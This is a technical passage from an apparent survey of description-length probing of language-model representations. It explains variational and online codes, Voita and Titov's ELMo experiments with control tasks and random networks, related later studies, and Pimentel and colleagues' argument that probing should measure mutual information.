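With a suitable prior, the variational code also shows how large a probe the labels require. Voita and Titov used a method for shrinking networks from *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (Louizos, Ullrich and Welling, 2017). Its priors favour weights near zero and tie together all the weights attached to the same unit, so that training removes whole units instead of scattered connections. If a unit saves fewer bits on the labels than its weights take to encode, the total code is shortest when those weights become pure noise around zero, and the unit can be deleted. The spread of each surviving weight determines how many digits to store for it. Voita and Titov replaced their probe's layers with layers of this type and trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, because pruning takes a long time. With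 real part-of-speech labels, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to a few dozen.

Some priors that favour zero do not define a code. The log-uniform prior gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, so its total probability is infinite, whereas Kraft's inequality allows a total of at most one. Variational dropout, a pruning method that Voita and Titov compare to theirs, uses this prior. *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (2017) explains that the divergence between a bell curve and this prior can be calculated only up to an infinite constant. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) adds that with the usual models the posterior is also improper, so the Bayesian interpretation has no foundation. If the software drops the constant, the result can still be used to compare two probes of the same shape, since the constant is the same for both,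 but it is no longer the length of a message that Alice could send.

### Training the probe twice instead of sending it

The online code needs no prior over weights. Alice sends a first block of labels with the uniform code, and she and Bob each train a probe on that block. She uses the trained probe to send the second block, they both retrain on the two blocks together, and so on until Bob has every label. If the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_s$ are the weights after training on the first $t_s$ labels, the codelength is

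$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} -\log_2 p_{\theta_s}(y_j \mid x_j).$$

Bob can train the same probe as Alice because he has the same training data and follows the same procedure. He had the representations from the start, and he has decoded the labels sent so far. He and Alice agreed in advance on the architecture, the learning algorithm, the rule for when to stop training, and a random seed, which is a number that makes a computer's random choices repeatable. With the same seed, both probes start from the same weights and see the examples in the same order. Blier and Ollivier note that Alice could also send settings such as the learning rate at the beginning, using a few bits. Voita and Titov stop training a standard probe when its loss on a separate development set no longer improves. Bob needs that set's labels to apply this rule, so the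 codelength assumes that he already has them.

Memorising labels, as the lookup table from the previous section does, helps Alice only where words recur, because she always sends a label before any probe has trained on it. The predictions for each block depend only on earlier labels, and multiplying them together gives a proper probability distribution over all label sequences, as Kraft's inequality requires. Dawid developed the underlying idea in 1984 and called it prequential, short for "predictive sequential".

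Voita and Titov used eleven blocks. The first ended at 0.1% of the data and each later one ended about twice as far along, with the last three ending at 25, 50 and 100%. On the Penn Treebank, the first block has about 950 labels, which take 5,200 bits to send. The last block is half of the corpus, and Alice sends it with a probe trained on the other half. The method takes ten rounds of training, but because the training sets double in size, together they contain about as many examples as the full data.

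Suppose Alice has 1,000 labels, each with four possible values, and her blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. She can use either of two representations, A or B.

| Labels sent | Labels already used for training | A, bits per label | A, bits | B, bits per label | B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 240 |
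| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| Total | | | 520 | | 740 |

The uniform code would take 2,000 bits, so the compression is 3.8 for A and 2.7 for B. Once the probes have trained on 400 labels, they predict equally well, so comparing only their final losses would show no difference between the representations. The 220-bit difference between the totals comes entirely from the second and third blocks, where the probe on B was still learning what the probe on A had already learned.

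Plotting these losses, with the number of labels sent on the horizontal axis and bits per label on the vertical axis, gives a descending staircase. Each block is a rectangle whose area is the number of bits needed to send it, so the description length is the total area under the staircase. The staircase is a form of learning curve, a plot of a probe's performance against the amount of training data. Learning curves usually show accuracy, and often put the amount of data on a logarithmic scale, which gives the early blocks more width than they have in this graph.

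### Reading off the model cost

The online code has no separate part for the weights, so Blier and Ollivier and, following them, Voita and Titov estimate the model's share of the codelength by subtraction. They train a final probe on all the data and calculate how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already had that probe. They subtract this number from the online codelength to get the extra bits needed because Bob didn't have the probe from the start.

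Suppose the final probe in the example needs 150 bits for all 1,000 labels with either representation. The model's share of the description length is then 370 bits for A and 590 for B. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this share as the area on the graph below the curve and above the final loss, which here is 0.15 bits per label. The four blocks contribute 185, 85, 70 and 30 bits to A's share. Half of it therefore comes from the first block, which needs the same number of bits with every representation because no probe has been trained yet. A larger first block would increase the model's share for both A and B without providing any information about the representations.

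For some years it was unclear whether this difference is the length of a description of the weights, because every bit of the online code encodes a label. Yang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions and on average over datasets, the difference is at least as large as the description length of the final weights, in a code suited to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce on those inputs. If training involves random choices, the bits-back argument applies here too, and only the information that the weights carry about the labels counts. The difference also includes the extra bits used because the early probes predicted worse than the true probabilities would allow, so it tends to overestimate the description length of the weights.

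The main condition is that the final model must give the training labels at least as high a probability as would an observer who knew the inputs, the final weights and how the training procedure behaves. A model can violate this by underfitting, or by memorising its labels so thoroughly that the weights nearly identify them. Yang and colleagues cannot check the condition directly. A length cannot be negative, but the difference was negative for three of the 99 image classifiers they trained. All three were small networks that got fewer than a quarter of their training labels right. A violation caused by memorisation would be harder to notice, and a large probe that has memorised a control task may come close to one.

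Researchers also disagree about which loss to subtract. Yang and colleagues use the final model's loss on the training labels, while Donoway and colleagues use its loss on test examples. The choice matters when a probe memorises. If the final probe in the example had memorised all 1,000 labels, its training loss would be zero, and all 520 bits for A would be attributed to the model. If its loss on new examples were still 0.15 bits per label, subtracting that for all 1,000 labels would again give 370 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which also uses held-out data, presents the subtraction as a heuristic that gives only a crude estimate but is convenient when a loss curve already exists. The total codelength is safer to compare because it doesn't depend on any of these choices.

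### Do the two codes agree?

Under strong assumptions, two-part, Bayesian and online codes all approach the same length as the amount of data grows, namely

$$n H(Y \mid X) + \frac{d}{2}\log_2 n,$$

up to a constant, where $d$ is the number of weights. The second term reflects how precisely the data can determine a weight. The uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each weight deserves $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, or about five for 1,000 labels. Neural networks usually satisfy none of the assumptions, one of which is that different weights always give different predictions.

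Blier and Ollivier found that the codes gave very different description lengths on MNIST and on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. For each code, they chose the network that gave the shortest description. The lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Images | Uniform code | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199 | 24.1 | 4.1 |
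| CIFAR10 | 166 | 89.0 | 45.3 |

The variational code was about six times as long as the online code on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR10, even though variational training minimises this length. (A figure of 22.2 is also reported for the variational code on MNIST.) Selection by variational codelength also favoured smaller networks. On CIFAR10, the network chosen this way classified fewer than 70% of the test images correctly, compared with 93% for the network chosen by online codelength.

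Blier and Ollivier suggest three possible causes. The first is that the optimisation may have stopped short of the best $\beta$. The second is that their $\beta$ treated all weights as independent, and perhaps no distribution of that form comes close to the true posterior. The third is that the exact Bayesian code may be longer than the online code. They thought the prior was an unlikely cause, since bell curves of various widths gave similar results.

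Voita and Titov found much better agreement when they applied both codes to probes on ELMo. In their part-of-speech experiment with control tasks, the online code was 6 to 17% longer than the variational code in every case, and the ranking of the layers was the same under both. They call the agreement surprising and speculate that the earlier gap was due to the particular variational method. That is plausible, because Blier and Ollivier tested only bell curves and closely related priors, not priors that allow whole units to be deleted with almost no increase in code length. But the difference between the learning problems could also explain the better agreement. A probe with two hidden layers on top of ELMo has far less to learn than a deep network that starts from pixels, so the model takes fewer bits to describe and the two code lengths have less room to differ. Running both variational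 methods on the same data would separate these explanations, but neither paper did this.

The agreement was also looser in Voita and Titov's second set of experiments, which covered seven linguistic tasks. The largest gap was 38%, on a task with fewer than 7,000 examples. On coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the two codes led to opposite conclusions about whether training had helped. The variational code was slightly longer for ELMo's second layer than for an untrained network (56,800 bits against 54,300), while the online code was clearly shorter (55,000 against 65,000). A large difference between two representations is thus likely to show up with either code, but when the difference is a few per cent, the result can depend on which code is used.

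### What makes a codelength too long

The length of the online code depends on the order of the data, unlike that of an exact Bayesian code, which is the same for every order. If a corpus begins with financial news, the first probes learn from financial news and do badly on whatever follows. Rare labels are a problem even in shuffled data. A tag that occurs once in 10,000 words will probably be missing from a first block of 950 words. A probe that has never seen a tag may give it a probability of one in a thousand or less, so its first few occurrences take ten bits or more each. Yang and colleagues mention a standard safeguard, which is to start with a small pseudo-count for every class so that no probability is ever zero. Researchers can also average over several orders. If they report the shortest codelength from many orders, they should count the bits that tell Bob which order to use,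 for example ten bits for the best of 1,000.

Large blocks make the code longer because Alice keeps using an old probe while new labels accumulate. In the example, the probe trained on 400 labels sends the next 600. If Alice retrained it after 700 labels and its loss on A fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits per label, she would save 12 bits on the last 300 labels. Splitting the first block could save more. If a probe trained on 50 labels had a loss of 1.4 bits per label, using it for labels 51 to 100 would save 30 bits compared with the uniform code. Computing the exact online codelength would require retraining after every label. Researchers instead let the blocks grow exponentially, because the loss tends to fall steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* notes. Most of the retraining then happens early, when the probe is changing fastest.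 Yang and colleagues used 40 blocks, and Blier and Ollivier started with eight images on MNIST and doubled from there.

A large network trained on a handful of examples fits them perfectly but then assigns high probability to wrong labels in the next block, which may take more bits to encode than with the uniform code. Savings on later blocks have to offset these extra bits before the total falls below the uniform code's, a delay known as the catch-up phenomenon. On CIFAR10, Blier and Ollivier's best network needed fewer bits per label than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but its total did not drop below the uniform code's until about 5,000.

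Their remedy was to let Alice switch between versions of the network saved after each epoch of training, up to ten. For each new block, she picks the version that encodes it in the fewest bits and tells Bob her choice, which takes about three bits. On CIFAR10, switching shortened the description from 45,300 bits to 34,900, so nearly a quarter of the original length had come from training for too long on too little data. On MNIST it made almost no difference. The size of the correction may also differ between two representations, because a representation with many dimensions makes it easier for a probe to fit a small block perfectly. Stopping early or calibrating the probe's probabilities on data that Bob already has would serve the same purpose.

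All of these errors make the code longer than the best one available. Any valid code gives an upper bound on the shortest description of the labels, and a better schedule, probe or prior could always lower it. A short codelength is therefore evidence of a regularity, since random labels almost never compress, but a long one may only mean that this code failed to exploit the regularity. Comparisons between representations are less reliable, because the difference between two upper bounds doesn't bound the difference between the shortest descriptions. If representation A gets a shorter code than B because this probe has trouble finding B's regularity, another code might need fewer bits for B than for A.

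### A test with known lengths

To measure how loose the bound is, researchers need labels whose shortest description they know in advance. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, constructed such labels for a language model. They paired families with items to make 192 combinations, gave each one of sixteen possible labels, and taught the model 128 of them. A random choice among sixteen labels takes four bits. By changing only the rule that generated the labels, they varied the number of independent choices that determined them, from one (4 bits) to 128, one for each combination taught (512 bits). The five conditions had 4, 64, 128, 256 and 512 bits. The labels look alike in all five, and the uniform code always takes 512 bits for the 128 labels.

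The online code put the five conditions in the right order, and its estimates were between 1.1 and 3.5 times the true length. The estimate for the 4-bit source was therefore at most 14 bits, so the code captured nearly all of the regularity. But David and colleagues got these results only after letting later blocks use the original model, without fine-tuning on the task, whenever that gave a shorter code. This is a form of switching, and it suggests that fine-tuning on the early blocks sometimes made predictions worse. Alice would have to tell Bob about each fallback, which hardly matters for a 512-bit source but could matter for a 4-bit one.

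The test also differs from probing because David and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how the language model computes, whereas a probe leaves the representations unchanged. The true lengths differed by at least a factor of two, so ranking them correctly shows that the online code can detect a doubling of the information in the labels. It doesn't show that the code can detect a smaller difference, such as the factor of 1.4 between 520 and 740 bits. If the overestimate varied between a factor of 1.1 and 3.5 across representations, it could easily reverse the ranking of two lengths that close, although it should vary less when the probe, the labels and the order of the labels are the same.

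David and colleagues also measured how small a file they could compress each adapter into while keeping 90% of its gain from training. The file sizes did not follow the order of the sources. A description length of 64 bits for a set of labels is therefore a poor guide to the size of the trained weights on disk, even when the online code has estimated that length well.

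## What does description length show that accuracy does not?

Nobody knows the true description length of ordinary linguistic labels, so researchers can test the measure only on comparisons whose outcome seems clear in advance. In 2020, Voita and Titov compared real parts of speech with randomly assigned ones, which should be less regular, and a trained network with one that had random weights, which should represent grammar less well. Both experiments used ELMo, which computes three vectors for each word. The vector at layer 0 depends only on the word, while layers 1 and 2 add information from the rest of the sentence.

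### Higher accuracy with a longer code

In the first experiment, Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's data and control task, which assigns each word type a random tag. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout, a setting that had produced low selectivity. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the test words and the codelength of the training labels in thousands of bits.

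| Layer | Accuracy, real / control | Variational code, real / control | Online code, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than parts of speech, so judged by accuracy, ELMo's word vectors encode random tags better. But the random tags took 64% more bits to send than the parts of speech with the variational code, and 75% more with the online code.

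Accuracy and description length seem to measure different things, although Voita and Titov conclude that description length is correct here and accuracy is not. At layer 0, *walk* has the same vector in every sentence, so no probe can tell from it whether the word is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. The control label depends only on the word, so the vector and the list of labels together determine it completely. Accuracy measures how well the probe does after learning that list, while description length also includes the bits needed to encode the list. The real labels leave more errors to correct, but their rule is short, presumably because words with similar vectors tend to have the same part of speech. When Voita and Titov counted the bits for the rule separately, the control labels needed several times as many as the real ones.

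At layers 1 and 2, accuracy is also higher for the real labels, by six to eight points, but the code for the control labels is five or six times as long as the code for the real ones. At layer 1, the variational code's compression is 59.76 for the real labels and 10.85 for the control labels. Voita and Titov write that the control codes are at least twice as long at every layer, but their table contradicts this at layer 0. The control code gets longer with each layer, which fits Hewitt and Liang's view that word identity is easier to extract near the input.

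Newer language models show a similar reversal. Wang and colleagues found that selectivity was negative at every stage of training, in both their models, for two grammatical properties: the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and the word's depth in the sentence's dependency tree. They explain that both properties depend more on syntactic context than on word identity, so a probe can more easily memorise a random value for each word than decode the true one. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training, so the models were probably learning something about them. The negative scores are hard to interpret because they don't show how long a rule the true or the random values require.

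The variational code also directly shows the rule's size, because training removes any unit that takes more bits to describe than it saves in encoding the labels. The table shows how many of the probe's 1,024 inputs, and of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, remained after training.

| Layer | Real labels | Control labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
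| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

At these sizes, including the connections to the 45 output scores, the layer 1 probe has about 40,000 of its original 2.07 million weights left when trained on the real labels and 307,000 when trained on the control labels. The control probe is about seven times as large at every layer. The complete message for the real labels at layer 1 is 85,000 bits long, so the remaining weights take at most about two bits each on average. Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for a probe small enough to be selective, but here training determined the size.

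### Ten probes and five random seeds

To test how much these results depended on the probe, Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real task in eight of the ten settings and lower only in the two with 50 units, so the choice of probe size would have determined which labels appeared better encoded. The code for the control labels was longer than the code for the real labels in all ten settings.

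The codes for the real labels barely changed from probe to probe. With the variational code, they ranged from 159,000 to 163,000 bits at layer 0, from 82,000 to 85,000 at layer 1 and from 99,000 to 103,000 at layer 2. The online codes varied by up to about 10%, and the ranges for the three layers didn't overlap with either code. The control codes varied much more. At layer 0, the online code grew from 275,000 bits with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to 438,000 with one of 50, probably because such a small probe can't store thousands of arbitrary pairs. Variational training can shrink a probe that is too large but can't enlarge one that is too small. So the stability that Voita and Titov report applies to the real labels and to the ordering of the codes, but the amount by which a control code exceeds a real one depends on the probe.

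They also trained the default probe from five random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, which reverses the ranking. Each gap is fewer than 100 of the 56,684 test words. Layer 1 had a clearly shorter codelength than layer 2 with every seed.

A stable ranking may still be wrong, and nobody knows independently which of the two layers represents parts of speech better. Selectivity is higher at layer 2, both in Hewitt and Liang's results and in the table above (7.9 points against 5.6 at layer 1). The ratio of the control code to the real code is also slightly higher at layer 2 (5.9 against 5.5 with the variational code). But the real labels alone take fewer bits at layer 1. The measures rank the layers differently because memorising the control task's random tags is harder at layer 2, which raises any score that uses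 those tags as a baseline but doesn't help Alice send real parts of speech. The length of the real code measures how briefly she can send them, and computing it requires no control task.

### Trained and random networks

The second experiment covered seven tasks. Besides parts of speech, the probes labeled grammatical constituents (noun phrases, verb phrases and so on), grammatical dependencies, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom), coreference, and the relation between two nouns. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors at layer 0 but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. This comparison tests what training adds to the way the network combines words. The table shows codelengths for four of the tasks at layer 1, in thousands of bits.

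| Task | Accuracy, trained / random | Variational code, trained / random | Online code, trained / random | Online code, layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 | 462 |
| Constituents | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 | 1,149 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 / 84.4 | 228 / 306 | 212 / 365 | 381 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 51 / 65 | 60 |

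At this layer, the trained network has the shorter code on all seven tasks, with either type of code. The exception is coreference at layer 2, which Voita and Titov do not discuss. There, the random network has the shorter variational code, but the trained network has the shorter online code. Each code gives only an upper bound on the description length, so it is reasonable to take the shorter of the two for each network. The random network's code is then slightly shorter, at 54,300 bits compared with 55,000 for the trained network.

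A standard probe's accuracy was 92.2% on the trained layer and 90.4% on the random one. The variational probe got 90.29% and 90.45%, so it lost about two points on the trained vectors and nothing on the random ones. It probably failed to find, or pruned away, something that a standard probe could use. This may be why the variational code did not show that the trained layer helps with coreference. The trained layer probably does help, but the evidence for that comes from the standard probe's accuracy and the online code.

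Accuracy distinguishes the two networks quite well on these tasks if we compare error rates. For parts of speech, the probe makes 2.2 errors per 100 words on the trained network and 4.3 on the random one. These error rates differ by a factor of about two, while the variational codes differ by a factor of 1.3. At layer 1, the error rates differ by a larger factor than the variational codes on all seven tasks. The case for preferring codelength to accuracy therefore rests mainly on the control task, where the probe at layer 0 made fewer errors on the random labels than on the real ones.

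The pruned probes were also nearly the same size for the trained network and the one with random weights. For parts of speech, the first layer of the probe shrank from 256 units to 42 on the trained network and 50 on the random one. For constituents, it shrank to 53 and 57. By contrast, the probe for random labels had seven times as many weights as the probe for real labels.

Codelength adds a common unit for comparing the effects of context and training. With the online code, moving from layer 0 to layer 1 of the random network saves 168,000 bits for parts of speech, which is 62% of what the trained layer 1 saves. The share is only 12% for constituents and 9% for semantic roles. Randomly mixing in the neighbouring words thus provides much of the help that context can give with parts of speech. It provides very little of the help with phrases and roles, at least for a probe that has to learn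 from the labels already sent. Voita and Titov write that the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one does. This is true of the online code's compression at layer 1, but not of the bits saved on parts of speech, because compression has the codelength in its denominator and a given saving raises it more when the code is already short.

The two random layers have almost identical codelengths, as one would expect of layers that have not been trained. Voita and Titov contrast this with the trained network, whose second layer they describe as worse than the first on every task. With the online code, however, the second layer has the shorter codelength on two tasks, named entities (26,000 bits against 27,000) and relations between nouns (8,600 against 8,800). Accuracy is also higher for the second layer on both.

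The experiments show that codelength tracks the strength of a regularity, and that it can separate the errors a probe still makes from the number of bits needed to describe the rule it has learned. But random tags and random weights are about the least structured baselines available, and ELMo is only one type of network. A measure could pass both tests and still give the wrong result when comparing two well-trained networks, or two layers of one network, where the differences are smaller and no baseline shows which result is right.

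### Removing the words that a probe can memorise

If memorisation inflates accuracy, researchers can also test probes only on words they can't have memorised. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets of the kind Voita and Titov used. They found that many test items also occur in the training data, always with the same label. They deleted these items from the test sets and compared BERT and the closely related RoBERTa with randomly initialised versions of both.

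On Penn Treebank parts of speech, the accuracy of a probe with one hidden layer fell from about 97% to 84% on trained BERT, and from about 83% to 49% on random BERT. The gap between trained and random BERT grew from 14 points to 35, without measuring any codelengths. The random networks lost more accuracy than the trained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets. But the method doesn't always work. When a linear probe had to decide whether a grammatical dependency links two given words in the Penn Treebank, it still scored 63 to 64% on both trained and random networks.

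Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue on theoretical grounds that, in the large-sample approximation, the model cost is $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, where neither the number of weights $d$ nor the number of labels $n$ depends on the representation. If so, the model cost is the same for trained and random networks, and the difference in codelength comes entirely from how well the probe fits. The nearly equal sizes of the pruned probes on trained and random ELMo are consistent with this. The control task results are not, because the model cost differed several-fold even though the vectors, the starting probe and the number of labels were all the same.

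A cleaned test set may be able to replace codelength for comparing a trained network with a random one on a large dataset. This is roughly what Ray Choudhury and Kalra claim, and they say they don't intend a general criticism of description-length probes. But cleaning requires someone to know which shortcut to remove, and they offer no automatic way to do it. Memorised labels increase the codelength whether or not anyone has noticed that the probe is memorising.

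### Description length on newer models

Researchers have since applied the measure to larger language models, sometimes to things other than their internal vectors. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate explanations. A highlight explanation scores each token in a prompt (a word or part of a word) by how much it contributed to the model's answer. In the experiment, the prompt includes a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, such as one that places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. The model may answer from the passage or from memory, and a good explanation should let a reader tell which it used.

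Sun and colleagues gave a probe the five highest scores in the passage and had it predict whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. In a second version with two passages, the probe received five scores from each and predicted which passage the model had used. The scores take the place of the representation here. Sun and colleagues computed the online codelength of the labels in bits per case. The study covered four explanation methods, four datasets and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

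Sun and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between scores and labels, as a share of the labels' entropy. They added the codelength because such estimates have no penalty for complexity and overfit easily. Feature ablation scores each token by deleting it and recording the change in the answer. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, these scores removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the labels in half of the cases. Sun and colleagues' own method, which reads the scores off a single influential attention head, removed about 16.5%. Two widely used methods, integrated gradients and the attention weights of the last layer, removed only about 9%, even though both do well on the usual tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. With two passages, the attention-head method removed the most uncertainty, about 25%.

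The codelengths showed the same trends as the mutual information, so choosing one over the other made little difference to the conclusions. That isn't surprising, since a rule that maps five or ten numbers to one of two labels can memorise little. Bits per case depend on how evenly the labels are split, so codelengths in this study are easiest to interpret as comparisons between explanation methods for the same model and dataset.

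The two measures give partly different results in a study of language models during training. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. At many points during training, they fitted variational probes for seven tasks, including parts of speech, dependencies, coreference, named entities and sentiment. They recorded the macro-F1 score, which is related to accuracy but gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. They also divided each codelength by the same model's codelength before training, so a lower ratio means a greater benefit from training.

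F1 scores and codelength ratios both began to improve after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and levelled off at about 10,000, with similar results across seeds. Larger models had higher F1 scores on both grammatical and semantic tasks. Their codelength ratios were also 5 to 10 percentage points lower on the semantic tasks, but on parts of speech, dependencies and coreference, the ratio ended up about the same for every model size.

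van der Wal and colleagues interpret F1 as the amount of information in a representation and the ratio as the efficiency with which the model represents it. On that reading, larger models contain more grammatical information but don't represent it more efficiently. There are less interesting explanations too. A larger model has longer vectors, so its probe has more weights to pay for. Its untrained version may also be a stronger baseline, which would keep the ratio up even if the codelength itself had fallen. And codelength gives each label the same weight, so an improvement on rare labels can raise macro-F1 noticeably while saving few bits. Publishing the codelengths for trained and untrained models separately, each split into errors and model cost, would help to tell these explanations apart.

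Other recent studies report compression as a routine score. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to measure how well models of word formation represent the phonological features of speech sounds. It divides the uniform codelength by the online codelength to make languages with datasets of different sizes comparable. This ratio doesn't correct for uneven labels, so a rare feature can score high even when the vectors contribute little. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the inverse ratio, so a low value means a strong regularity. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code beyond language, to a model of time series.

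Some researchers use description length to test whether they have removed information from a representation. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to classify texts while removing information about the gender, race or age of the people involved. They reported the description length of those attributes alongside F1, and took an increase as a sign that the removal had worked. A long code is weaker evidence that information is absent than a short code is that it is present, because the probe may have missed a regularity. Earlier work had shown that a newly trained classifier can sometimes recover an attribute even when the classifier used during the removal performs at chance. Description length is a more sensitive test than accuracy, but it can't prove that the information is gone.

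The principle behind model cost can also be useful when no codelength is computed. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026), a study of how language models reason, uses it to check whether its probes could have reached their accuracy by memorising. Suppose there are $N$ two-way labels that behave like coin tosses, and the probe's weights can hold at most $P$ bits. The predictions then can't carry more than $P$ bits of information about the labels, so the probe's accuracy on its own training data can exceed 50% only by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{P/N}$. With 10,000 bits of weights and a million labels, the limit is about 56%. If such a probe gets 90% right, the labels can't be random relative to the vectors it reads, and the study concludes that the language model must already contain information about them. This conclusion holds only if the labels are hard to compute from the input. A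 small probe could learn a simple property, such as the length of the prompt, from vectors that do little more than preserve the text, because the rule for computing it is short.

All of these studies measure the code length of labels. A model that compresses its own training data well may help little in compressing a particular set of labels. In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) trained small language models on two artificial datasets. One was full of repetitive patterns irrelevant to the labels, and the other had fewer such patterns but much clearer cues to the labels. A compression score based on how well each model predicted its own data was better for the repetitive dataset with all three random seeds. But when Li tested probes on sequences with altered background patterns, the model trained on the other dataset gave higher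 accuracy with two of the three seeds.

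## Can a representation hold more information than the input it came from?

Description length, which Voita and Titov proposed as a measure in 2020, includes what a probe has to learn before it can predict the labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, published the same year, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues instead defined what a representation encodes as its mutual information with the labels. They used probes to estimate this quantity and regarded the amount a probe had to learn as irrelevant. They proved that, under this definition, a representation almost always carries exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence it came from, whatever the network has learned.

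### The case for the best probe

Subtracting a probe's expected cross-entropy from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a higher bound, which is closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the probe that predicts best on held-out data, however large it is. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes of varying depth and width and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

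Hewitt and Liang had asked whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. The vector is the probe's only information about a new sentence, so any accuracy beyond guessing must come from information in the vector. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is a large part of learning a language. The ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table with no trained weights, and choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are poor lookup tables. They respond to the example of the large probe that mislabelled *Systems* as a plural by arguing that larger probes make fewer mistakes overall and are therefore less likely to mislead. In Hewitt and Liang's results, however, the large probe's advantage over the linear one was only a tenth of a percentage point.

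Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy by writing the probe's expected loss as

$$H(Y) - I(X;Y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

They argue that the loss can be low either because the mutual information is high or because the divergence is small, meaning that the probe has learned the task well. This is right when comparing representations. If the loss is 0.3 bits with one and 0.4 with another, either term may account for the difference. But the argument fails for a single loss near zero. The first two terms add up to $H(Y \mid X)$, and neither this sum nor the divergence can be negative, so both must be small. A good probe therefore can't make up for information that the vectors lack. If "encode" refers to mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues are right about which probe to use.

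### The no-gain theorem

Let $S$ be a sentence together with the position of one of its words, and let $X = f(S)$ be the vector the network computes for that word. The theorem requires that different values of $S$ always give different vectors. The proof has four steps.

1. Anyone who knows the sentence can compute the vector, so being told the vector as well doesn't help: $H(Y \mid S) = H(Y \mid S, X)$.
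2. Additional knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so $H(Y \mid S, X) \le H(Y \mid X)$.
3. Together, these give $H(Y \mid S) \le H(Y \mid X)$. Subtracting both sides from $H(Y)$ gives $I(X;Y) \le I(S;Y)$. This is the data-processing inequality, which holds for any function $f$.
4. Because no two sentences share a vector, each vector determines its sentence, and $f$ has an inverse. The same argument with $S$ and $X$ exchanged gives $I(S;Y) \le I(X;Y)$.

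A representation can't hold more information about the labels than its input does, and if every input gets a distinct vector, it holds exactly as much. The same would be true of a machine that gave every sentence an arbitrary serial number. The number identifies the sentence, so it holds all the information the sentence does about the label, even though nobody could tell a noun from a verb by looking at serial numbers.

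Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences get different vectors. They argued that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so an exact coincidence has essentially no chance of occurring, ignoring the limited precision of computers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this assumption for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design of GPT and most later language models. The squared distance between two prompts' last-token vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero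 probability of making the vectors coincide. The probability stays zero during training because gradient descent can't map a set of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

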